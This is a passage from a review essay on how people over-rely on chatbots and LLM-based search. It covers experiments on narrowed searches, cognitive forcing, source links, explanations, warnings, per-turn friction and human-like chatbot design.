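| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

ChatGPT's replies moved opinions even though they mentioned the opposing view. But they did not consistently move opinions more than Google's results did, and on nuclear energy the effect was much smaller. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies, but it suggests that biased wording is a problem in search as well as in chatbots. If people word their questions in a more one-sided way in a chat, as Sharma and colleagues found, the harm from chat would come mainly from what people type.

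Leung and Urminsky ruled out the possibility that the search term alone had influenced people. When they showed 251 participants the same balanced results but let them believe that these came from different terms, opinions did not differ. The effect extended to behaviour. Among Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

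A second search did not solve the problem in a study of 130 people, whose final beliefs about caffeine followed their initial beliefs at least as closely after two searches as after one. This suggests that the number of questions is a poor measure of breadth, since a user can ask ten questions and stay within the same assumption. Asking people before they searched how the opposite search term might change their beliefs helped more. The gap in beliefs between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks then fell by about half, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

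The researchers also had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities, and secretly gave them one of two versions of it. One had instructions to provide the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with pros and cons. Both could use about 250 words. People who got the broader answers ended up with a more positive view of ageing (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant.

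This shows that a chatbot can offer a wider view without annoying its users or writing longer replies, but not that users' beliefs became more accurate. Testing that would require comparing each group's beliefs with the evidence on ageing. On some questions, balance would make beliefs less accurate. For example, a reply that gave equal space to the pros and cons of treating cancer with ginger would be broader than a plain warning, but more dangerous. Leung similarly says in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* that researchers still need to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

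### The first answer ends the search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied a question of fact, which makes errors easier to identify. Their 90 participants were asked five times to choose the better of two sport utility vehicles (SUVs) for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used a search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

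Unlike a chatbot, the tool treated each query separately and could not refer to earlier ones, because the researchers wanted to test the effect of the answers rather than of conversation. The study's results therefore show the effect of replacing a list of links with one written answer.

| | Search engine | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
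| Complexity of queries (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct on four routine pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the difficult pair | 93% | 47% |

Users of the LLM tool asked fewer but more complex questions, where complexity is the number of elements in a query (up to two vehicles, up to two measurements and the calculation). On the routine pairs, they halved their time without losing accuracy, so the narrower search was more efficient.

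The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers chose because GPT-3.5 often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This error made the vehicle with the most space appear to have the least. Of the 51 people with the LLM tool, 30 asked a single question. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer and 7 a right one, and all 30 made choices that matched the answer they received. Another 10 asked two questions, and their choices also matched the tool's answers. The remaining 11 asked four or more questions, and all chose correctly.

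Those 11 participants never saw the error, because all of their queries returned correct answers. Nobody in the experiment asked again about a measurement after receiving a wrong one, even though the figure was oddly small for a large SUV. Most of the 23 had pasted the whole task into the tool, which seems to have made the error more likely. Asking several questions protected people here by changing the answers they received, not by making them more suspicious. Users of the tool rated its results as no less reliable than the search engine group rated theirs.

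Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether colour highlighting could get people searching again. In a second experiment, 120 people used an LLM tool based on GPT-3, an older model that provides the probability of each piece of text it produces. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red. A second group also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a third saw no highlighting. On a difficult pair, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red and 58% with red and green.

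Colour highlighting led people to ask more follow-up questions where these were useful. Among people who asked a complete question at the start, only 2 of 19 without highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up on the difficult pair, the same number as on an easy one. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the easy pair and 15 of 31 on the difficult one.

This is a better result than Villavicencio and colleagues obtained with red shading, which increased agreement with the AI. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the numbers on which the choice depended, rather than any improbable word. For the difficult pair, they also gave the model the correct measurements on every query except the first, so a user who asked again was likely to get the right answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake.

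### Learning from a summary

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun proposed in 2025 that people develop shallower knowledge from an LLM's summary than from web links, even when the core facts are the same, because they do not have to find and combine the information themselves. Their abstract, reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports support for this from seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

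In one of the studies, 1,501 people judged advice without knowing whether its writers had used an LLM or a web search. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found the advice written after LLM use less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Because the judges did not know how the writers had searched, prejudice against AI can't explain their ratings. But the quality of advice depends on effort as well as knowledge, and a writer who has just received a tidy summary may feel there is little to add. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that people with a personal stake in what they learn might behave differently.

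Melumad and Yun attribute the effect to the summary rather than the conversation. If they are right, an AI summary at the top of a search page should have much the same effect, and removing a chatbot's name and friendly manner would not help. How much the loss matters depends on the user's purpose. Checking whether a garden centre is open doesn't require deeper understanding, but someone who wants to grow vegetables every year needs to understand how soil and watering affect them, and may use what they learn from an hour of reading many times.

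### Fewer websites without worse choices

In an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025), summarised by Yazan and colleagues, people used either Google or ChatGPT to choose the best of several options, and could also visit other websites. ChatGPT users visited fewer websites but did not choose worse. Liang and colleagues (2025) found something similar when people used both Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search across 24 tasks. With the chat, people clicked less and finished sooner. Their results were no different, but they felt more successful, which is a small sign of over-trust.

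Other experiments that Yazan and colleagues describe had less favourable results. In Kim and colleagues' study of medical questions, participants with an AI checked facts less often and gave fewer correct answers than those without one. Si and colleagues (2024) had people judge factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but less accurate when the explanation was wrong.

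These findings are consistent with each other if the effect of a narrow search depends on whether the chatbot's answer is right. The unopened pages would mostly have confirmed a correct answer, but they might have revealed the error in a wrong one. An average over many tasks can hide the losses from wrong answers, such as the one on the last pair of SUVs in Spatharioti and colleagues' study.

Reading more pages does not always improve people's judgment. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), searching online to evaluate news made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable results, and a good summary could have spared them some of those pages. A summary can also include arguments that a person would not have chosen to read. Sharma and colleagues found that search engine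 users opened more articles supporting their own views, whereas a neutral chat that combines both sides shows everyone some opposing material, even if they read it less closely.

Records of everyday use are harder to interpret. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of Google searches now end without a click on an external website, and that this share has risen as people have taken up generative AI. The timing does not prove that one trend caused the other. The paper also discusses findings consistent with a link between LLM use and greater individual exploration. If users spend the time they save on new questions, a chatbot could narrow each search but widen the range of subjects they look into.

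### When stopping early is a mistake

Whether a quick search is efficient depends on how often it fails and how much time each failure loses. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, the LLM tool saved 1.8 minutes per choice but lowered accuracy on the difficult pair by 46 percentage points. If a wrong choice loses the user 60 minutes, the lower accuracy adds an average loss of 0.46 × 60 = 27.6 minutes per difficult pair. Assuming equal accuracy on the routine pairs, the tool saves time overall only if fewer than 1.8 ÷ 27.6, or about 6.5%, of choices are difficult. One in five was difficult in the experiment, so the average loss would be 5.5 minutes per choice, about three times the saving. The break-even point would differ for another model or decision.

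The same reasoning applies to alternatives. Suppose a chatbot recommends three hotels, and ten more minutes of searching has a 20% chance of finding an equally good one for $30 less. The extra search is worth $6 on average, and many people would reasonably skip it. If the user is choosing a flat and has the same chance of saving $30 a month for a year, the search is worth $72 on average.

To decide whether to keep searching, a user needs some idea of how many options the chatbot left out, but the wording of the user's question can hide this. Leung describes how a shopper who searches for a particular brand or feature may never see competing products, and so cannot compare them. An experiment cannot detect this loss if it offers a fixed choice between two SUVs or starts everyone with the same list. Researchers would have to let people propose their own options, with and without first seeing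 the chatbot's suggestions, and judge the quality of the options they missed.

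## Design features that prompt users to check

Asking people for their own options before they see a chatbot's suggestions is a way to measure narrowed attention, but it might also reduce the narrowing, because people can then compare the suggestions with their own ideas. Designers can also encourage checking later, by adding links, reasons, hedges, coloured figures or verification buttons to the answer, displaying a warning, or building a small obstacle into every turn.

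Judging a feature that prompts users to check requires knowing how it changes their acceptance of both wrong and right answers, and how much of their time and patience it takes. Few experiments measure all of this, and several of the most informative used a simulated AI instead of a chatbot.

### Thinking before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors may work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. A step that makes people think about the case in front of them might interrupt this habit.

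Their 199 participants, all online workers, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and with what, and gave reasons for the replacements. It identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. The rest used one of three kinds of cognitive forcing:

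- They chose their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.
- They waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion while a message told them that it was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Participants without the AI found it for 49% of the same meals, so cognitive forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. On the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

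Buçinca and colleagues do not report underreliance, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. As the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, this implies the following accuracy on the other three quarters:

Without forcing: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

With forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

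Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have lowered participants' accuracy by about 5 points when the advice was right, which would explain why their overall accuracy hardly changed. If the 19-point gain and the 5-point loss stayed the same, forcing would lower users' overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this less clearly. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not trust or like them significantly less, or find the task significantly harder. The claim depends more on a correlation between doing well when the AI was wrong and trusting and liking the system less. Participants who did well may have felt that way because they had noticed the AI's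 errors, not because the extra step annoyed them.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. With forcing, overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy effort more and from 50% to 37% among those who enjoy it less, but only the first drop was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think, so it could widen a gap between users. The evidence for this is weak, because they report no test of whether the two drops differ, and the share of correct ingredients rose by similar amounts in both groups (21 and 17 points).

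In this experiment, people with less need for cognition followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as evidence that such people overrely more. They did not do better on those meals, because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient. The participants who trusted and liked cognitive forcing less than the ordinary design were those who enjoy mental effort, although one might expect them to welcome it.

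The evidence on cognitive forcing in LLM chatbots is thinner. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested a chatbot based on GPT-4o that made users draft their own response to each prompt before the model commented on the draft and added to it. The 24 participants felt more ownership of a short text written this way than of one written with an ordinary chatbot, but they did not remember it significantly better. Chen and Gero suggest that participants could still contribute an idea and then adopt the model's finished prose without reading it closely. The researchers planted no errors, so the results don't show whether drafting first makes people reject wrong answers.

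Chen and Gero also summarise work by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to an LLM could fix which information and positions people later considered. Starting without the LLM could lead to better critical thinking, but only when people had enough time for the task. This suggests that committing first could reduce narrowed attention as well as overreliance, but may fail when users are rushed.

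Two chatbot experiments show that such steps are not enough on their own. Users of He and colleagues' GPT-4 agent judged each loan application before seeing advice, and Shaw and Nave's participants saw advice only if they asked for it, but both groups still usually gave in to wrong advice. They might have done worse without these steps, but neither experiment included that comparison.

### Links and reasons

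A chatbot can give users something to check its factual answers against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment on two common additions, links to sources and explanations. The 308 American participants answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional LLM whose replies the researchers prepared with GPT-4o. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants saw one reply per question and could open its links, but could not continue the conversation or search the web.

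Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links or both.

| Reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Time spent when wrong | Wanted to ask more when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 min | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 min | 27.6% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 min | 47.1% |
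| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 min | 25.6% |

Links alone reduced overreliance by 10 points and underreliance by 6, but added about half a minute per wrong answer. An explanation reduced underreliance by 11 points but raised overreliance by nearly 5. When a reply had both, the explanation cancelled most of the protection that the links gave.

The acceptance rates for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly. Many participants probably already believed the wrong answers, which would explain why they accepted wrong answers shown on their own more often than right ones shown the same way.

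The reply that leads to the least overreliance is not always the most useful one. Participants were 8.7 points more accurate with links alone than with both additions when Theta was wrong, but 6.5 points less accurate when it was right. Links alone therefore give higher overall accuracy only if the LLM is right on less than about 57% of the questions. If it were right on 90%, the rates in the table imply that users would be 69% accurate with links alone and 74% accurate with both.

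Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 did so every time links were available. When participants opened a link after a wrong answer, they reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when links were available but they opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so this difference may partly reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. In the same researchers' earlier study, where participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 64%, compared with 26% in this one, perhaps because people check more when a researcher is listening.

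Adding links raised participants' accuracy from 19.5% to about 27% when Theta's answer was wrong, but they opened a link in only a quarter of those cases. Clicking does not easily explain the whole gain. If only clicking helped, the people who clicked would have got only about 5% right without the links, which is implausibly low. Chance may have inflated the gain, or the links may have reminded some people not to take the answer for granted.

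The links in this experiment were also better than those users may encounter, since they all led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Links that don't support the answer could make it more convincing without helping anyone check it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors usually gave up their own right answer when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one.

### Why a reason can make a wrong answer convincing

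The researchers produced Theta's explanations by asking GPT-4o why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and GPT-4o supplied reasons either way. In replies without links, participants rated how well these reasons justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. If a model can write equally good explanations for right and wrong answers, the presence of an explanation is no evidence that the answer is right.

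Such an explanation gives reasons for an answer, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers. People who believe this have a reason to trust the answers.

An explanation also makes people feel that they know enough. When the answer was wrong, an explanation lowered the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. The drop was about as large when the answer was right, so participants' satisfaction depended on whether they received an explanation, not on whether it was true. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that a coherent explanation satisfies people's wish for a definite answer and so stops them from checking further. Their paper is a polemic without an experiment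 on users, but the drop in follow-up questions fits their argument.

Explanations can still help in some cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited by Chen and Gero, found that people's reliance on an AI changes with the effort it takes to engage with its information. If people weigh effort against benefit, an explanation should reduce overreliance when checking the answer takes less effort with it than solving the task.

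An explanation can make a chatbot's answer sound better without making it easier to check. If a chatbot recommends a drug and explains that it blocks a certain enzyme, the user would have to learn about the enzyme to check this, which might take longer than asking a pharmacist. Listing each departure and arrival in a recommended train journey is more useful, because a traveller can see within seconds that the second train leaves before the first one arrives, whereas finding the connection herself might take ten minutes.

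Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves, which made them easy to check. The reply to the question about Brazil was "yes", but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, so Brazil's share is roughly half. Another reply stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

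The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so they were comparing different questions, and the three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, most participants accepted an answer that the next few lines refuted. The researchers suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. Accurate highlighting would let users spot a contradiction at a glance, but the researchers did not test this. They also couldn't measure whether contradictions lead people to reject right answers, since none of the explanations for right answers contained any.

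Xu and colleagues propose having several AI agents argue against one another, so that users see the disagreement and have to decide for themselves. This could expose errors that users would miss in a single confident reply. It could also cast doubt on correct answers, because an agent assigned to object will object to those too.

### Warnings about error

A warning is easier to add than any of these features, as it takes only a sentence. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants played doctors who had to detect an invented disease in images of tissue. They judged whether each image contained more dark or more light cells, while a simulated AI labelled it as positive or negative. The AI was wrong on 10 of the first 60 images, and all 10 were of the same kind, with a 60 to 40 split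 between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither statement. In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment also included a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of image on which the AI was wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

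| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI's wrong label | Errors afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People can go on making an AI's mistake after they stop using the AI, as the last column shows. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more errors on their own than those who had never used it.

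The evidence that warnings work is mixed. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without information, but only in the second half of the images with AI, and it did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group. They still conclude from this experiment that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment. But in the third, a preregistered repeat with an extra group, warned and unwarned users of the AI did not differ significantly, either while using it or afterwards.

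Vicente and Matute still see some protection in the third experiment, because the warned group's later errors did not differ significantly from those of people who never had the AI, while the unwarned group's did. But testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and the 9-point difference between them could be due to chance. In the second and third experiments combined, the overreliance rate was about 24% with the general warning and 32% without it, so the warning's effect is probably real but modest.

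None of the experiments found that warned participants made noticeably more errors on images the AI had labelled correctly, so there was no sign of underreliance. This was easy to avoid in the task because people rarely made mistakes without the AI and could check a doubtful label by looking at the cells below it. A warning might do more harm with a chatbot, whose users often can't tell which answers to doubt.

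The AI's errors were also easy to learn because they all involved one kind of image. In the second and third experiments, more than 80% of the AI's users said they had noticed errors. In the first experiment, the group without any information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet it followed the wrong labels most often. Like Skitka's students, these participants did not overestimate the AI, so a better estimate of its accuracy would hardly have helped them.

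### A small obstacle at every turn

A warning at the start leaves the rest of the interaction unchanged. Chen and Gero instead built friction into each exchange with a chatbot. They reviewed 73 earlier designs and grouped most of them into three mechanisms: making users contribute something, restricting their access to the reply, and changing the reply itself. They then built two frictions for each mechanism and asked 24 participants to write eight paragraphs each, of 50 to 80 words, on subjects such as nuclear power. Participants were to write one paragraph with each of the six frictions, one with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o, and one without any AI. Because of a keyboard problem, the results for one friction come from 23 people.

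After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt it was their own. At the end, they wrote down what they remembered of each text (recall) and tried to pick out one of their own sentences from four options (recognition). The table compares each friction with the ordinary chatbot, which scored 2.00 for ownership.

| Mechanism | What the friction does | Increase in felt ownership | Significantly better memory |
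|---|---|---|---|
| User contributes | Prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Recall |
| User contributes | User drafts a response before the model replies | 1.04 | None |
| Access restricted | Reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 | Recall |
| Access restricted | Reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Recall |
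| Reply changed | Reply is limited to one sentence | 1.38 | Recall and recognition |
| Reply changed | Model responds only with questions | 2.25 | Recall and recognition |

All six frictions increased workload and took longer. Participants averaged 3.15 minutes on a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, and over 6 minutes with the word minimum or the chatbot that only asked questions. The word minimum also frustrated people most. One participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Drafting a response first caused the smallest increase in frustration.

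The two frictions that improved both measures of memory kept the model from supplying a ready-to-use paragraph. When replies were limited to one sentence, participants sent an average of six prompts instead of two. One participant asked separately for the advantages of nuclear power, its disadvantages and ways to overcome them. Having to ask for each part might counteract narrowed attention by leading users to consider more sides of a subject. But some of the increase is unavoidable when each reply contains so little, and the researchers did not measure whether the finished paragraphs covered more of the subject.

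Restricting access instead made participants ask for shorter replies or give up on the reply altogether. One said, "I just wrote it myself." Keeping the text visible required holding down four keys, which left no hand free to open a source and distracted other participants from the content.

Writing without AI gave participants a stronger sense of ownership and better memory of their text than any of the frictions did, and it took less time on average. The simplest way to help people remember and own a short text is therefore to leave the chatbot out. Friction is worthwhile only when the chatbot contributes something users lack, such as facts, and Chen and Gero chose subjects that required none. They also didn't measure how often participants accepted wrong statements. Ownership is a poor substitute for that measure, because people may check a claim less carefully once they think of it as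 their own.

### The features compared

The following table compares the results. Each change is measured against the version without the feature, except for contradictions, which are compared with a consistent explanation.

| Feature | Participants and system | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 online workers, simulated AI | 64% to 48% | Not reported; accuracy probably fell slightly | More complex; a 30-second wait in one version |
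| Links to sources | 308 US adults, replies prepared with GPT-4o | 78% to 68% | 67% to 73% | 11 to 30 seconds per question |
| Explanation | Same | 78% to 83% | 67% to 78% | 2 to 10 seconds per question |
| Links and explanation | Same | 78% to 77% | 67% to 80% | 15 to 33 seconds per question |
| Contradiction in the explanation | Same | 83% to 70% | Not tested | No measured cost |
| General warning (Vicente and Matute) | 198 and 243 online participants, simulated AI | 30% to 17%, then 35% to 32% | No clear change | One screen to read |
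| Friction at each turn (Chen and Gero) | 24 adults, live GPT-4o chatbot | Not measured | Not measured | Up to 3.4 minutes per paragraph, more workload |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the features. The table includes one live chatbot, and it is the only entry without a count of wrong answers. The other entries show how a feature affects people's response to a single piece of advice, but chatbot users who doubt an answer can also ask the chatbot about it, and a second confident reply may persuade them.

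### What happens when the novelty wears off

These experiments were short. Participants took about 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' study and spent only a few minutes with each friction in Chen and Gero's. In experiments this short, a feature that works because it is unfamiliar would appear effective, even if the effect would fade with use.

Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention gives a reason to expect habituation. If people look less at a gauge that rarely shows a fault, they should also put less thought into a step that rarely reveals an error. A user who has to write her own answer before every reply may begin to type whatever the interface accepts. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the warning's effect may have faded within minutes. Warned participants made more errors in the second half of the images with AI than in the first, although unwarned participants did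 too. In the first experiment, however, errors remained steady in the group that read "20% wrong", so a specific figure may stay effective longer than a general caution.

Some participants immediately found ways around the 20-word minimum. It came with a filter against repeated text, but one participant padded prompts with strings of single letters, and another pasted in text the model had written earlier. Both met the requirement without doing the thinking it was supposed to prompt. A stricter filter would stop these tricks but also block some honest prompts.

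Adding friction to every answer also takes a lot of time per error prevented when errors are rare. Suppose a 30-second wait lowers the acceptance of wrong answers from 64% to 48%, the average effect that Buçinca and colleagues found for cognitive forcing. If 25 of 100 answers are wrong, the waits take 50 minutes and prevent four errors, or 12.5 minutes for each. If only five are wrong, the same 50 minutes prevent 0.8 errors, or more than an hour for each. If the system can pick out 20 doubtful answers that include four of those five wrong ones, waits on those 20 alone take 10 minutes and prevent 0.64 errors, about 16 minutes for each.

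Buçinca and colleagues recommend this kind of selective forcing, which would also give users less opportunity to get used to it. It requires a good estimate of which answers are doubtful, and a chatbot's stated confidence often doesn't provide one. Users may also assume that an answer without friction is safe, as they may with unshaded words.

Chatbots can also let users choose when to turn friction on. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted this, because questions that help someone form an opinion are a nuisance to someone who already has one and only needs evidence. OpenAI introduced such an option in July 2025 with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which works through problems step by step instead of just giving the answer. But the users who trust the chatbot most have the least reason to turn such a feature on.

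A field trial could settle much of this by assigning ordinary users to a chatbot with or without a feature for several months, inserting a few harmless errors, and counting how many the users notice in the first week and the last. Haliburton and colleagues (2024) tested friction over a long period outside the laboratory, but they studied smartphone overuse. Getting users to put the phone away counts as success in that setting, but chatbot users are worse off if friction makes them give up on a good answer.

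Companies have an obvious reason to avoid friction, since users can switch to a chatbot that answers immediately. Ibrahim and colleagues list frictionless interfaces as a cause of overreliance because such interfaces give users the impression that checking is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues blame a commercial "dogma" of zero friction, but their evidence covers what researchers write about rather than why companies design chatbots as they do. They used a computer to classify 1,223 research papers and found that 67% of those from early 2026 favoured frictionless use.

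The ratings of Theta's replies are better evidence of the commercial problem. Participants found replies with both links and an explanation the most helpful, even when the answer was wrong, and were least likely to want to ask follow-up questions after reading them. They also accepted 77% of the wrong answers in this format. A company that chose its format by user satisfaction would therefore probably include both features, even though the explanation cancels most of the protection that the links provide.

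## Making the system less like a person, or not a chat at all

Links, warnings and waiting times don't change a chatbot's person-like manner. Some researchers would rather make the chatbot less like a person, or replace the chat with another kind of tool. Peter, Riemer and West discuss both sides of the dispute in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025). In a passage quoted in MindBlog's *Benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025), they ask whether to "lean into the human-like abilities" of LLMs or to "dehumanize" them.

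A designer can remove the personality and keep the chat, or the reverse. Some early cash machines, for example, had a personality but no chat.

### The case against a person-like chatbot

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued for building tools rather than artificial persons. He calls the wish to build machines that seem human a "zombie idea" because it never dies. La Nación's *Disonancia cognitiva. Chatbots que fingen ser humanos y sus riesgos*, a Spanish version of a New York Times article, describes his work for a bank in the 1970s. Customers were wary of cash machines, so some banks put a human face on them, most famously a blonde teller called Tillie. Tillie didn't last, and Shneiderman thinks people don't need chatbots to pretend to be human either. But a cash machine offers a few transactions that fit on buttons, whereas people ask chatbots about anything. Chatbots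 with personalities have also attracted hundreds of millions of users.

Shneiderman also objects that a chatbot's "I" hides who is responsible. In place of ChatGPT's apology that it could not help with a request, he proposed a reply, quoted by FlowingData, stating that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly warns that human-like framing leads people to see AI systems as independent decision-makers instead of tools that institutions build. This is a good reason for impersonal wording, but it is separate from overreliance, because knowing that OpenAI designed a system doesn't tell a user whether its answer is right.

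One can set out the critics' argument about reliance in four steps:

1. People take a person-like manner as a sign of competence or goodwill.
2. A chatbot can have this manner whether its answers are right or wrong.
3. The manner therefore makes people rely on a chatbot more than its accuracy justifies.
4. Removing the manner, or the chat, would reduce this overreliance without causing a greater loss.

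*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) defends the first two steps by comparing chatbots with factory automation. Operators learn how far to trust a machine by watching it perform, whereas trust in a chatbot comes partly from the conversation, which can mask errors. This contrast is too sharp, because Skitka's students watched their flight aid perform and still followed its errors. In the Lorraine study, people followed the supposed chatbot COCCO more than the supposed researcher Hugo, so seeming like a machine can also suggest competence.

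Steyvers and colleagues found that users could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations, which supports the second step. The third step has less support and depends heavily on Yazan and colleagues' comparison of a warm and a neutral chatbot. *Personality over Precision* (2025) also cites earlier research in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed human. Noticing an error normally draws attention back to the evidence, and a human-like manner could weaken that effect if this finding holds. Freire and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet established that human-like design causes people to keep relying on a machine to think for them over the long term.

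The fourth step is the least certain, because it requires a test of what replaces the human-like chatbot.

### One answer and the user's agency

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) object to the chat format itself. They are concerned with user agency, by which they mean people's ability to direct their interactions with AI, judge the results and influence how companies develop it.

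A chatbot usually returns a single answer, and the user cannot see which perspectives it omits, so users have less agency than the freedom to type anything suggests. The chatbot's cooperative style also discourages objections. Chatbots often end a reply by offering several next steps, but these do not suggest that the reply might be wrong, and a user who wants to contest it has to work out how. Spreadsheets, by contrast, show their assumptions in formulas, and search engines return sources that the user has to compare.

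Much of this argument is about single answers rather than conversation. An AI summary above search results also hides what it leaves out, and a chatbot can give three competing answers. Ghosh and colleagues themselves recommend chatbots that offer several perspectives. They also recommend explanations, which they say help users understand outputs and diagnose errors. Adding explanations is risky, because they made people accept more of Theta's wrong answers and want to ask fewer follow-up questions.

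The paper argues against using chat for nearly everything, but it does not call for an end to chatbots. It accepts that conversation benefits language learners, people with certain disabilities and others who struggle with ordinary computer interfaces.

### The case for keeping it

The most practical defence of chatbots is that people can use them without training. Peter, West and Riemer (2025), in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, note that a chatbot can adapt complex information to a person's level of understanding, which could help with legal services and public health. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) makes a broader case for "carefully calibrated" human-like cues, citing benefits such as legal tools that non-experts can use and better adherence in online healthcare. It also criticises research for concentrating on the risks.

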